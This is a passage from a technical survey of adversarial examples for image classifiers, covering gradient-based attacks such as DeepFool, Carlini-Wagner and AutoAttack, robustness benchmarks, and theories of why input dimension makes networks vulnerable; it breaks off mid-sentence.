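DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeatedly applies the distance calculation for linear classifiers, using the gradients of the logits in place of the weights. The attacker finds the class with the nearest estimated boundary and moves by |f|·w/‖w‖₂², where f is that class's logit minus the original class's logit, and w is the gradient of f. This step would land exactly on the boundary if the logits were linear. If the label hasn't changed, the attacker computes the gradients at the new point and repeats the calculation, possibly with a different class. For an L-infinity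 perturbation, the step is |f|·sign(w)/‖w‖₁.

With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. Suppose that after the attacker has moved a distance t along its path, the original class's score exceeds the other's by 2 − 3t + t². The boundary is at t = 1. The first step reaches 0.67 and the second 0.93, and later steps approach 1 without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to carry it over the boundary.

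If the lead is 2 − t − t² instead, the boundary is still at t = 1, but the first step goes to t = 2. The label has changed, so the method stops there with a perturbation twice as long as necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say their method is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation. On four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, its perturbations were between 4% and 23% shorter than those from the iterative optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues. It took about a second or less per image, while the optimiser took from two seconds to more than 50.

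Carlini and Wagner kept the slower approach of running an optimiser, but changed what it minimises. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(largest other logit − logit of t, 0)

The second term is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target, and zero otherwise. The constant c sets how much weight this term gets relative to keeping the perturbation short. If c is too small, the attack stays near the original image and fails, and if c is too large, the attack succeeds but the perturbation is longer than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that works.

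Carlini and Wagner also avoid clipping. They write each pixel of the perturbed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, so the optimiser can adjust w freely. This allows the use of optimisers with momentum, which clipping can disrupt because it changes the point from which the next step starts. The attack can require a lot of computation. To compare loss functions, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimiser steps each, a total of 200,000 steps for one perturbation.

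### Why a saturated loss gives useless gradients

The choice of logits over probabilities matters because of how softmax behaves on a confident network. For the true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

−(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i

where z denotes the logits, p the probabilities, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is almost 1, every coefficient is almost 0. The loss is then saturated: the logits may still respond strongly to the pixels, but hardly any of that response reaches the loss.

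PGD can use a very small gradient, since its L∞ and L2 steps both ignore the gradient's overall length, but it stalls when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. If the true class's logit exceeds a single rival's by 110, the rival's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. The computed cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack does not change the input. The gradient of the logit difference, ∇z_i − ∇z_y, is not multiplied by these probabilities, so it remains usable at any level of confidence.

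Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all entries of its gradient were zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy had little effect. PGD found many more adversarial examples after they divided all the logits by a constant, which keeps the logits in the same order and so cannot change any predicted label.

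Gradients that do not round to zero still cause difficulties for an attacker who also minimises the perturbation's length. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly on the way from an image to its adversarial example. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep later. A loss based on that probability needs a huge weight c before the attack changes the image, and the same c then outweighs the length term. For a loss that pushes the target's probability up to one half, the average c was about a million, and the attack reached only 55% of randomly chosen targets, compared with all of them when the loss used the logit difference.

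Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for the cross-entropy on the target class, reporting an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because when the target t has probability near 0, the coefficient 1 − p_t is near 1 and the loss should not be saturated at the start. In their tests, attacks using this loss did reach every target, with perturbations about 25% longer than those from the logit difference.

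Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image. The defense was an early case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 researchers had many attacks to choose from, each with settings they could tune well or badly. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices by running the same four attacks with the same settings on every network.

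Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which reduces the step size during the run so that early steps explore the ball and later ones refine the best point found. The attacker starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the ball, and adds some momentum from the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, the attacker reviews progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then more often. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss, the attacker halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The attacker does the same if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last review.

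One version uses the cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the logit difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change this value, so inflating the logits can't saturate the loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

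Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than making the step adaptive. On 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the best ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD on the same loss lowered this to 54.00%, while ordinary PGD on the DLR loss lowered it to 50.47%. Auto-PGD on the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation using linearised boundaries, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is the share of test images on which all four attacks fail.

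The next table shows how much the attacks differ, with accuracies in percent. It includes two networks by Mądry and colleagues and three CIFAR-10 defences, by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The budget is about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
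| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The first row supports the claim that PGD represents other first-order attacks. Three years of better methods lowered the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had measured with 20 steps by less than two percentage points. The fourth row shows that the claim does not hold in general. On that network, accuracy was 89.48% under an attack on the cross-entropy and zero under another first-order attack. PGD on the cross-entropy therefore represents other first-order attacks well on some networks trained against it, but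 not on every network.

A network that resists first-order attacks may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The strongest single attack on both the MNIST network and the defence by Xiao and colleagues was the one that used no gradients. Combining attacks was even more effective against the defence by Xiao and colleagues, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published deterministic networks and found lower robust accuracy than had been reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, whose designers had already used PGD with 180 restarts, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Not every evaluation needs all four of AutoAttack's components. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB because it was much weaker than the others on the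 networks tested there.

### Why the result is an upper bound

AutoAttack, like any attack, can miss adversarial examples. The robust accuracy it measures is therefore an upper bound on the true value, unless the network's output is random.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and occasionally a proof gives a lower bound. For one MNIST network trained so that its robustness can be verified, Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. Such tight bounds are unusual. Croce and Hein note that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

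Elsewhere, the only check is a stronger attack, and Croce and colleagues invite researchers to submit attacks designed for a specific defence. MeanSparse (2024) shows why such attacks are needed. It adds operations to an existing robust network to suppress small variations in the internal features. According to RobustBench, the modified network has 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the original. But when attackers replaced the added operations with a smoother approximation for computing gradients, Auto-PGD lowered the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original's.

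### Current robust accuracy

The unmodified network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is first in the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images. The best robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's 2020 test was 59.53%. The record has stood since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still places the network first, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on RobustBench for this budget, the newest from 2024.

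On ImageNet at 4/255, a version of MeanSparse reached 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024, up from 59.56% for the network it modified. Given the CIFAR-10 result, the 0.08-point gain means little, and about 59.6% is a fair figure for both networks. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% for the one ImageNet network they tested at this budget.

For CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, the best network in the 2020 test kept 72.91% accuracy under attack. That figure is now a historical baseline, since *VanillaBench* lists 20 models for this budget, the latest from 2024.

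Progress at 8/255 has required a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images and attacked each with ten PGD steps, which they estimate multiplies the computation per training step by nine. They used a range of smaller runs to extrapolate how robust accuracy grows with network size, data and image quality. The curve flattens near 90%, about the accuracy they estimate for people on the attacked images. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for larger training runs alone to be a practical way to reach that accuracy.

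## How the number of inputs amplifies small changes

Changing one pixel by 8/255 has almost no effect on a network's output, but changing every pixel by that amount in the right direction can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results. The sign step under an L-infinity budget of ε raises this sum by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. If the weights average m in absolute value, the increase is εmn.

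The step's L-infinity size is ε regardless of the number of inputs, but its effect on the output is proportional to that number. With ε = 0.01 and an average weight magnitude of m = 0.1, the attack raises the output by 0.1 when there are 100 inputs and by 10 when there are 10,000. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography" because a linear unit responds to the signal that matches its weights, even if the image contains much stronger signals.

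### Smaller weights and the square root of d

The sum εmn grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that in real networks m falls as the number of inputs rises. Training starts from random weights, and standard initialization methods make these smaller for units with more inputs, because otherwise the signal would grow or fade from one layer to the next.

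For a linear unit with d inputs, such a recipe gives each weight a variance of 1/d. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, each of the d products adds 1/d to the output's variance, for a total of 1. The size of a typical weight is therefore proportional to 1/√d. The attacker adds up d terms of this size, so the gain grows like d/√d = √d.

Gaussian weights with variance 1/d have an average absolute size of about 0.80/√d, so the gain is about 0.80 × ε√d. The table compares this gain at ε = 8/255 with the typical effect of changing each input by the same amount in a random direction.

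| Inputs (d) | Image size | Average weight | Gain from the sign step | Effect of random signs | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | MNIST | 0.029 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 | 0.014 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 150,528 | ImageNet | 0.002 | 9.7 | 0.03 | 1 |

The attack changes the output by less than its typical value at MNIST size, and by almost ten times its typical value at ImageNet size. The number of inputs grows 192-fold from MNIST to ImageNet. The gain would grow by the same factor if the weights stayed the same size, but because they shrink as the number of inputs grows, it grows about 14-fold.

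The example understates the gains for most real networks, because inputs with a mean square of 1 are usually pixel values divided by their standard deviation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used a standard deviation of about 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 turns a change of 8/255 into 0.16, so both the gain and the effect of random signs become five times as large.

### Random changes of the same size

The random-sign change in the table has the same L-infinity and L2 length as the attack, but it has little effect because about half of its terms raise the output and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net change in the output has a standard deviation of ε times the L2 norm of the weights, and that norm is about 1 at every d. The attack therefore moves the output about 0.80√d times as far as the random-sign change does, or 22 times as far for an MNIST image and 310 times as far for an ImageNet image.

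Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why training on noisy images gives little protection. The expected dot product between zero-mean noise and any fixed direction is zero, so the noise usually leaves the loss about where it was, and sometimes lowers it. They tested this on the kind of maxout network that had misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits after a sign step of 0.25. Training with a random +ε or −ε on every pixel left the error at 86.2%, and training with uniform noise between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. Training on the sign perturbations themselves, with a larger network, reduced it to 17.9%. (All of these figures are for the single-step attack.)

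### L2 budgets for images of different sizes

Under a fixed L2 budget, the gain of this linear unit does not grow with d, because it depends on the L2 norm of the weights, which stays near 1. The gain grows as √d only if the change allowed per pixel stays constant as the image grows.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that this is the right comparison, so their rule for matching budgets between norms also covers images of different sizes:

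ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

where ε_p is the budget for an Lp attack and ε_∞ is the same for images of every size. An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would correspond to 3.5 on ImageNet, which has 49 times as many input values. They also justify the rule by the ratio of signal to noise. Natural images have roughly the same average squared pixel value at any resolution, so the L2 length of an image grows like √d, and a perturbation has to grow at the same rate to remain an equal fraction of it.

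With budgets set this way, the choice of norm no longer affects how the gain grows. The budget contributes a factor of d^(1/p), and the dual norm of the gradient contributes d^(1/q) times the typical derivative size. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the gain is proportional to d times the typical derivative size. Derivatives would have to shrink like 1/d to keep the gain constant as images grow, but standard initialisation shrinks them only like 1/√d.

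### The theorem for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the √d law from one unit to deep networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They used the initialisation of He and colleagues, in which the weights of a unit with k inputs each have a variance of 2/k.

The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it outputs zero. The weights are uncorrelated, so the expected square of the sum is the sum of the expected squares. Each layer multiplies a path's expected square by 1/k, which is the product of 2/k for the weight and ½ for the chance that the ReLU lets the path through.

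In a CIFAR-10 network with hidden layers of 500 and 100 units, 500 × 100 paths connect a pixel to a logit, and each has an expected square of 1/3,072 × 1/500 × 1/100. Summing over the paths cancels the hidden-layer widths and leaves 1/3,072, or 1/d. Making the network wider or deeper doesn't change this.

A random walk gives the same result for convolutional networks, where each unit receives only a small patch of the layer below. The walk starts at the logit and moves back towards the image, choosing one incoming connection at random at every unit. The probability that it ends at a given input value equals the expected square of the logit's derivative with respect to that value. These probabilities sum to 1, so if all d input values are equally likely end points, each expected square is 1/d.

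A typical derivative is therefore proportional to 1/√d, the L2 norm of the gradient does not depend on d, and the L1 norm grows like √d. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, so it scales the same way.

The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, that no path crosses the same layer twice, and that the weights have mean zero, the stated variance and no correlation with one another. For the individual derivatives, it also assumes that all pixels have equivalent sets of paths to the output. Fully connected networks satisfy this last assumption exactly, and convolutional networks satisfy it except near the image border. The proof does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It also does not cover trained networks, because training correlates the weights, so for them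 the law is a prediction that needs testing.

### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

If large gradients cause the vulnerability, training should be able to reduce it by penalising them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that adversarial training already does this to first order. Suppose each training step uses the average of the loss on an image and the loss on its perturbed version. Replacing the second term with its linear estimate gives

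½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the dual norm of the input gradient. Training on sign-method perturbations thus approximates a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient. Training on L2 perturbations approximates a penalty on its L2 norm, which Drucker and LeCun had proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. The equivalence holds only while the linear estimate is accurate, so it becomes less reliable as ε grows.

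Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10. They trained some with an L1 or L2 gradient penalty, some with single-step adversarial training in L-infinity or L2, some with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and some with an older penalty on the differences between the logits' gradients. They varied the strength of each method, attacked every network with PGD, and counted how often the predicted label changed. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255.

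When the researchers plotted each network's vulnerability against its average gradient size, the points fell close to a single curve, whichever method had produced the network. Each gradient penalty also gave almost exactly the same gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy as the corresponding form of adversarial training. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were nearly proportional across networks, so reducing one also reduced the other. Replacing PGD with single-step attacks or DeepFool changed the level of vulnerability but not the shape of its relationship to gradient size.

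This is good evidence that the gradient determines vulnerability to very small changes. But the attack budget was about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a linear estimate is most accurate close to the original image.

### Enlarging CIFAR-10 images

The √d law predicts that a larger image is easier to attack even if it contains no additional information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues created such images by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 or 256 pixels a side by duplicating pixels. The largest have 196,608 input values, 64 times as many as the originals, so the law predicts an eightfold increase in the L1 norm of the gradient.

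Each image size had its own network, and all the networks had the same number of weights. In the networks for larger images, the inputs of each filter were spaced out so that the filter covered the same part of the picture. The attack budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255.

After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the gradient on test images grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every input size. The law therefore also held for trained networks, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had proved it only for untrained ones.

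As adversarial training with PGD got stronger, the gradient grew more slowly with image size, until size made no difference. Accuracy barely fell before the gradient had almost stopped growing with size. At equal accuracy, PGD-trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

On the training images, by contrast, the gradients kept shrinking after about 50 passes through the data and became independent of image size, even without adversarial training. On test images they kept growing in line with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network tends to keep the large gradients it had at initialisation away from the training images. Training past the point where the cross-entropy on test images was lowest still improved accuracy but considerably increased vulnerability.

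Even at this small budget, the loss rose about twice as much as the linear estimate, because the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as the gradients around it. The ratio between the two stayed fairly stable during training, so the gradient at the original image was still a good measure for ranking the networks.

The extra pixels in a real high-resolution photograph carry information, unlike those in an enlarged one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, both at their original 256 pixels a side and in reduced copies. Vulnerability again grew with image size. But PGD-trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and vulnerability on the originals than on the reduced copies, so shrinking the images would have been a poor defence.

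### Do activations grow as well?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument from dimension. They accept that a sign perturbation changes the output of a linear unit by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. But they argue that if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the ordinary output w·x grows in proportion too, so the ratio between the two stays constant and additional inputs don't make the attack more effective. They instead attribute adversarial examples to the position of the decision boundary relative to the data.

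Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. They trained one classifier on the original 28 by 28 pixel images and another on copies enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation, which have 51 times as many inputs. They added slight random noise to both sets. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of the digits. Raising the error rate to 99% took an L2 perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155. If the required change per pixel had shrunk in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, the second figure would have been about 0.023.

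The result agrees with the scaling argument once the argument accounts for the size of the weights. Suppose an enlarged image contains k copies of every original pixel. The output then depends only on the sum of the k weights in each group of copies. A support vector machine penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest for a given total when the weights are equal, so each weight is 1/k of the original one. The weights therefore shrink like 1/d instead of 1/√d. Their absolute values add up to the same total as before, so an L-infinity attack changes the output by the same amount at either size. The L2 distance to the boundary should grow by a factor of √k, or 200/28 = 7.1, and in the experiment it grew by a factor of 6.7.

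A randomly initialised layer does not average the copies in this way, because its k weights for each group have different signs. On any ordinary image, where all the copies are equal, these weights largely cancel in the sum and have little effect. An attacker can change the copies separately so that the weights' effects add up instead. Ordinary training does not fix this in a fully connected first layer. Because the copies are always equal, backpropagation gives their weights equal updates, which leaves the differences between the weights unchanged. Only something that acts on those differences, such as a penalty on large weights or adversarial training, can remove them.

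Tanay and Griffin's claim that w·x grows in proportion to d also requires weights that line up with the images. If the weights are random, with mean zero and fixed size, the terms of w·x largely cancel and the output grows only like √d. The change caused by the attack grows like d, so it still increases relative to the output. Their objection does hold against the broader claim that many inputs are enough to make any linear classifier fragile.

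Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that making all the initial weights smaller would not work, because in a deep network the signal would fade before it reached the output, and training would fail. Average pooling is more promising. A pooling layer that replaces k neighbouring values with their mean has fixed weights of 1/k, the scaling that removes the effect. They proved that if average pooling alone reduces an image to a single value per channel, the L1 norm of the logits' gradients at initialisation no longer depends on d.

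They then trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with average pooling, 20 that took the maximum of neighbouring values and 20 that skipped positions instead. All three designs were about equally accurate, but the average-pooling networks were the most robust. Those networks were still more vulnerable than the theorem predicts, because training had increased their gradients about tenfold. The choice of layers can therefore reduce the effect before training, but it doesn't control how training changes it.

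### Theorems about spread-out data

The √d law follows from the network's weights and assumes nothing about the images. Other theorems reach similar conclusions from the way data fill a high-dimensional space, and they apply to every classifier. They rely on "concentration of measure", the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all points lie close to any region that is not very small. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises this work as showing that if a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few regions of non-negligible size, most points have a near neighbour in a different region.

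Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task of this kind, in which a network classifies points by which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, they lie on. In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet PGD, restricted to the surface of the inner sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

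They proved that for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√d

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. For an accuracy of 99% it is 2.33, which gives a distance of about 0.10 in 500 dimensions. To double the distance, a model would have to reduce its error rate from 1% to about two in a million. The networks they trained came close to this limit, whatever their design.

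The theorem applies only to models that make some errors. With unlimited training data, a simpler network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a related result that needs no assumptions about how images are distributed, because the randomness comes from added noise. It applies an inequality for Gaussian distributions to the set of images that a network gets wrong. Suppose the network misclassifies 1% of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 of an error in L2. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. The inequality is exact for a linear classifier, because this distance is largest when the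 errors fill one side of a flat boundary. The result fits the comparison of random and adversarial changes above, since occasional errors under long random noise imply that much shorter perturbations also cause errors.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a bound for images, treated as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. It covers any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

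1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. (Their theorem is printed with 2πε² in the exponent, but the inequality behind it gives πε².) A class spread evenly over the cube has U = 1, and for ε = 1 the probability is then at least 99.3%. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, while the diagonal of the cube grows like √d, to 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. A perturbation of length 1 thus becomes a smaller and smaller change per pixel. For L-infinity attacks the bound is very weak. At 8/255 the formula gives a negative number even for an evenly spread class, and Shafahi and colleagues show that the weakness is real and not a fault of the proof.

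An evenly spread class would consist almost entirely of images that look like static. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that the bound for spheres probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Shafahi and colleagues examined this limitation by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical ones. They proved that the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, so the best achievable robustness per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool as the images grew. Adversarially trained networks could resist perturbations twice as large when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and twice as large again at 112, as the proof allows. Shafahi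 and colleagues attributed the ordinary networks' weakness to training, which agrees with what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

They also compared MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of inputs (3,136 and 3,072, respectively). CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so the variety of the images evidently matters as well as their size.

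### Classes that occupy a small volume

Human vision suggests that a robust classifier for photographs is possible, so some assumption of the theorems must be false for photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed that if a robust classifier exists for L2 perturbations of size ε, at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−dε). They call such a class "concentrated". Later work uses "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a phenomenon with nearly the opposite consequence.

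Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues showed that one does exist if each class occupies its own region and the regions remain almost entirely separate after one of them expands by 2ε. This classifier assigns every point within ε of a class's region to that class. They also constructed an example on a sphere, with one class packed tightly around a point and the other spread over the rest, in which a flat boundary separates the classes robustly. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information about this example.

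The result proves that a robust classifier exists under these conditions, but not that training will find it. It also does not show whether photographs meet the separation condition, which is very hard to check.

### Real images at four resolutions

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues measured how localisation and vulnerability change with image size. They shrank large images, so the subject of each image stayed the same. They used VegSeed, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, which covers 30 kinds of dish; and ResynthDB, which contains AI-generated images, where the task is to identify which of ten generators produced each one.

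To measure localisation, they enclosed all the images of a class in the smallest box aligned with the main directions in which those images vary. They then took the negative logarithm of the box's volume and divided it by d to get λ. On a scale where a pixel's full range is 1, a λ of 0.80 means the box is 0.45 wide in a typical direction, and a λ of 2.91 means it is 0.05 wide. The volume would shrink exponentially with d even if λ stayed constant, but λ increased with resolution in all three datasets, so the volume shrank faster still.

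The growth may be smaller than it looks. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 dimensions, and the researchers had about 30,000 images per class, most of them altered copies of a few hundred or a few thousand originals. With so few images for that many dimensions, the narrowest directions tend to appear narrower than they are.

The bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous even at the lowest values of λ. At λ = 0.80, it becomes informative only if the mean squared change per pixel exceeds about 0.25, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by half the brightness range. Attacks that succeed in practice need a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

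Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained four network designs on images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They combined each design with no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression or noise removal, for 192 networks in total. They used an iterative L2 attack to search for the smallest perturbation that changed each correct label. The table gives the mean squared change that was enough to change the label of 90% of the images, for the most robust network at each size.

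| Dataset | Average λ, 32 pixels | Average λ, 96 pixels | Change needed, 64 pixels | Change needed, 400 pixels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 times |

For Food-30, the typical change per pixel value that the attacks needed fell from about 4.5/255 to 1.9/255, even though the classes became more localised, which should in principle make robustness easier to achieve.

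Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side increases d 39-fold. Under a √d law, the change per pixel would shrink by √39, and its square by 39. The reductions in the table are smaller than that, as the work on enlarged images would suggest, since almost all of the networks in the table had adversarial training. Networks without a defence varied too widely for a single power of d to describe them all. On Food-30 the reduction was 8-fold for ResNet-50 and 28-fold for MobileNet, and on ResynthDB it was about 130-fold for ResNet-50.

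Targeted attacks followed the same trend. On Food-30, they needed on average 3.6 times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks at 64 pixels, and 2.6 times at 400 pixels.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or some property of neural networks. The results for enlarged CIFAR-10 and MNIST images suggest a property of the networks, because enlarging the images added pixels but no information. The results for reduced photographs are harder to interpret, because shrinking also removes detail that a network may rely on. The effect was largest for ResynthDB, where the researchers suggest that classification depends on weaker cues.

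The size of the first layer's weights alone doesn't explain the results for one of their designs. It resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to CLIP, a pretrained image encoder whose weights stay fixed, so a larger image adds no weights. On Food-30, without a defence, the change needed still fell from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 pixels to 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ at 400. This may be partly because an attacker who controls only a 64-pixel image cannot set the encoder's 224-pixel input freely. But the change needed also fell by almost half between 256 and 400 pixels, where the attacker already controls more values than the encoder receives. The resizing step may also contribute, if it gives some pixels more influence than others and the attacker concentrates the change on those.

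## Why networks are nearly linear over the distance an attack covers

A single gradient step works well only if the gradient stays roughly constant along the step. This seems unlikely in a ReLU network. Each unit's output has a corner where its input is zero, so the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and one attack on a large network can switch thousands of units.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that networks are nearly linear because people build them to be easy to train. Gradients pass through a ReLU unit unchanged when the unit is active, but shrink on the flat parts of a curved activation function such as the sigmoid. Designers therefore choose ReLU units, or tune a sigmoid network so that its units mostly stay on the steep, almost straight part of the curve. This explains why individual units are nearly linear, but not why the bends in thousands of units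 don't add up to a strongly curved function.

### Many small linear pieces

A ReLU unit is on if its input is positive and off if it is negative. While no unit switches, the network is a fixed linear function of the image. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, write it as a product of matrices,

f(x) = Wₜ · … · W₂ · W₁ · x

in which the entries that belong to switched-off units are zero. The product of the matrices is the gradient of f. (The formula is for a network with one output and no biases, the constants that many networks add to each unit's input.) The network therefore divides the space of images into regions, one for each pattern of on and off units, and the gradient is constant within each region.

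A network with one hidden layer shows how much the gradient changes from region to region. Let

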